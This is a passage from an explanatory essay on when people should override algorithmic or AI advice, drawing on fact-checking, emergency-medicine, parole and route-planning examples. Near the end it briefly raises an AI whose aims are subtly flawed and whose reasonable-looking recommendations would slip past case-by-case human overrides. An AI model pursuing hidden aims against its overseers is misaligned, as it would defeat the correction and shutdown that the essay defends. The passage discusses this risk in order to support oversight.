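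These results show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The model also assumes that the organization knows the person's priorities and that the person handles probabilities perfectly. Xu treats the 2021 draft of Article 14 as requiring a person to decide every case, which is more than the final law requires. In the model, a rule that only lets people step in would do less harm if they did so only when they had strong information.

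The agency in the example can avoid this problem by asking the worker to report what the family said and then applying its own threshold to the answer.

### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

An organization can also automate some decisions and leave the rest to people. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people classified a statement correctly when they saw a given probability from the AI. A person should decide only at the probabilities where people are more accurate than the AI.

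| AI's probability that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and have people decide those to which it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. In a second experiment, this policy classified 74.9% of statements correctly, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's probability and decided every case. The researchers had predicted the results of all five policies they tested to within 2 percentage points. Hiding the AI's probability from the people who decided the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%), since it gave them little information about those cases.

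Under this policy, people contribute less as the AI improves. With GPT-4o, they would decide 45.5% of the statements and raise accuracy by 2.3 points over full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would decide 13.9% and raise it by only 0.4 points.

Under such a policy, people can't override the AI when it is confident, which is a serious weakness if the AI is missing a fact. If a planner has no flood data, for example, even a driver who has seen the water couldn't overrule it. Letting people decide all the confident cases would probably spoil more good decisions than it corrected bad ones. A narrow exception for specific facts could keep most of the corrections and spoil far fewer good decisions.

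Before writing such an exception, an organization should find out whether its experts know anything that the algorithm doesn't. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's is not enough, because an expert can have valuable extra facts and still do worse overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a better test. If $X$ is the algorithm's inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat Y$ the expert's decision, an expert with nothing to add satisfies

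$$Y\perp\hat Y\mid X$$

If an expert knows nothing relevant beyond the inputs, then among cases with identical inputs, the expert's decisions are unrelated to the outcomes. The test pairs up such cases and swaps the expert's decisions within each pair. If the expert knows nothing extra, the swaps should reduce errors about as often as they increase them.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin, to estimate who needs hospital care. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time.

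Yet the doctors did know something that the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2. One possible reason is that doctors can ask about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't included in the score. The test can't show what the doctors knew or how best to use it.

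A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used the same patients to study where the doctors' knowledge was useful. It sorted the patients into seven groups so that no simple model could tell patients in the same group apart. Adding the doctor's judgment in every group didn't significantly improve the predictions. But a policy that consulted the doctor in only one group, and automated 86% of all decisions, cut the admission rate among patients who didn't need hospital care from 77.0% to 53.6%.

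That policy would be hard to adopt because it would send home 26 of every 1,000 patients who need hospital care. Doctors send home 3, and clinical guidelines allow at most 10. The result is more useful for showing where to look for the doctors' extra information than as a rule for an emergency room.

Regulators could apply the same test to insurers. They could find pairs of patients whom the algorithm can't distinguish, where a reviewer approved care for one and refused it for the other, and ask independent doctors which patient needed the care. If the reviewers' decisions matched the doctors' judgments no more often than chance, reviewing each case individually would be a formality, however complete the files were.

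### When a rule should require an override

A mandatory deviation rule names a trigger, such as water across the road, and obliges people to set the advice aside when they see it. Suppose the advice is wrong in a share $q$ of the cases with the trigger. Following wrong advice costs $L$, and departing from right advice costs $C$. Without the rule, people would depart in a share $h$ of the cases where the advice is wrong and $f$ of those where it is right. If the alternative is safe, the rule does better than discretion when

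$$q(1-h)L>(1-q)(1-f)C$$

The left side is the harm people would fail to prevent if they could choose, and the right side is the loss from the extra needless departures the rule causes.

Suppose the road is impassable in 30% of the cases in which a driver sees water across it. As before, getting stuck is as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, and a needless detour takes 20 minutes. Without a rule, drivers turn back in 90% of the dangerous cases and half of the harmless ones. The rule requiring them to turn back prevents an average loss of 90 minutes per sighting and adds an average of 7 minutes of detours. The rule is worth having even though most of the detours will be unnecessary and most drivers would have turned back anyway.

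The formula directly supports three conditions. The trigger must strongly predict wrong advice, ignoring it must do substantial harm, and the alternative must be safe. Two more conditions make the rule workable. People must be able to observe the trigger, or they will argue about whether it has occurred. The trigger must also not be among the advisor's inputs, or the rule may count the same fact twice.

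The flooded road passes all five tests, while an officer's worry about a prisoner's drug problem fails most of them when the advisor is a parole score that recommends release:

| Condition | Water across the road | Worry about drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes | A drug test is, an impression isn't |
| Outside the advisor's inputs | Yes, if the planner has no live flood data | Usually not |
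| Strongly predictive | Yes | Not once the score has counted it |
| Costly to ignore | Yes | Sometimes |
| Safe alternative | The hill road | None, since staying in prison is itself a serious harm |

For someone who considers a new crime three times as bad as needless detention, refusing parole is justified only above a 25% risk. If a concern about drugs raises the estimated risk from 15% to 18%, the risk is still below that threshold, so a rule requiring refusal would do more harm than good. A US policy let officers raise the risk level of people convicted of sex offenses. That trigger was easy to observe but predicted new arrests poorly.

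A mandatory rule can still work well for parole scores. If the prison discovers that a score was based on the criminal record of another man with the same name, everyone can verify the mistake and the score is worthless. The rule should require a new calculation before the hearing. It should not require refusal or release, because the mistake shows only that the old score is unreliable.

A rule can also require a milder response than rejecting the advice. For a neighbor's secondhand report of a flood, the company could require a phone call instead of a detour. For a price or a forecast, it could set a limit. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a gas station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon while the station around the corner charges $4.80. The manager caps the price at $5.00 and otherwise follows the software.

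Chen and colleagues show that a fixed cap usually brings no benefit once an algorithm has enough data to find the best price. A cap can still help if the algorithm doesn't account for a competitor, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from corrupted data. Mandatory rules therefore need regular review. Once the company connects flood sensors to the planner, the old rule may send drivers on detours for puddles the planner already accounts for.

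### Reasons to keep the power to override

All of these rules aim at better decisions on average. People may also want to keep the power to override an AI that is more accurate than they are.

When many people use the same AI, they can all make the same mistake at once. Imagine 1,000 clinics facing the same new disease. If each clinic's doctor has an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong treatment, about 100 clinics will get it wrong, and hardly ever more than 130. An AI with an 8% chance of being wrong does better on average, but if every clinic follows it, all 1,000 will get it wrong when it does. If some clinics can choose another treatment, their results may reveal the mistake, but if every clinic must follow the AI, there are no other results to compare.

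People also disagree about what a decision should achieve. A bail score may predict new crimes accurately, but it can't determine how many people a county should jail to prevent one crime. A judge can override the score because of a defensible view on that question, but a public rule would usually be a fairer way to express that view than one judge's habits.

Someone who always follows the advice may also lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Berger and colleagues describe early education studies suggesting that students learn less when they rely too heavily on AI, and others finding that people benefit from trying a problem themselves first. They see this as a reason to favor independent judgment, because it keeps people practicing. The long-term effects are still unclear.

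Finally, the AI's own aims may be flawed in ways that its record doesn't show. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A long record of accurate recommendations in ordinary situations is weak evidence of how such a system would act if its aims conflicted with people's.

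People disagree about how long humans should keep this power. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

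The argument against letting people keep the power to override an AI is that their mistakes harm others. If human decisions are 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, as Agarwal and colleagues estimate for fact-checkers with the newest model, people make 34 additional mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. In medicine, some of those mistakes would kill patients. The power to override also lets people act on prejudice, and if they rarely use it well, it creates the false reassurance that Green warns about. It also does little to protect against an AI with subtly wrong aims, because the AI's recommendations would look reasonable.

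These objections apply mainly to overriding individual decisions. An organization can forbid that and still keep the power to correct the system or switch it off. That is enough to deal with many shared errors, contested aims and flawed values once somebody notices them. In aviation, for example, pilots must follow TCAS commands in the air, but after the Überlingen collision engineers changed the software to make it better at reversing its commands when one of the planes isn't following them.

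If a road is flooded, the company can't correct the planner in the few seconds before a driver reaches the water. Local facts of this kind are the best reason to let the person on the spot override a single recommendation, even if only the company may make any other change.
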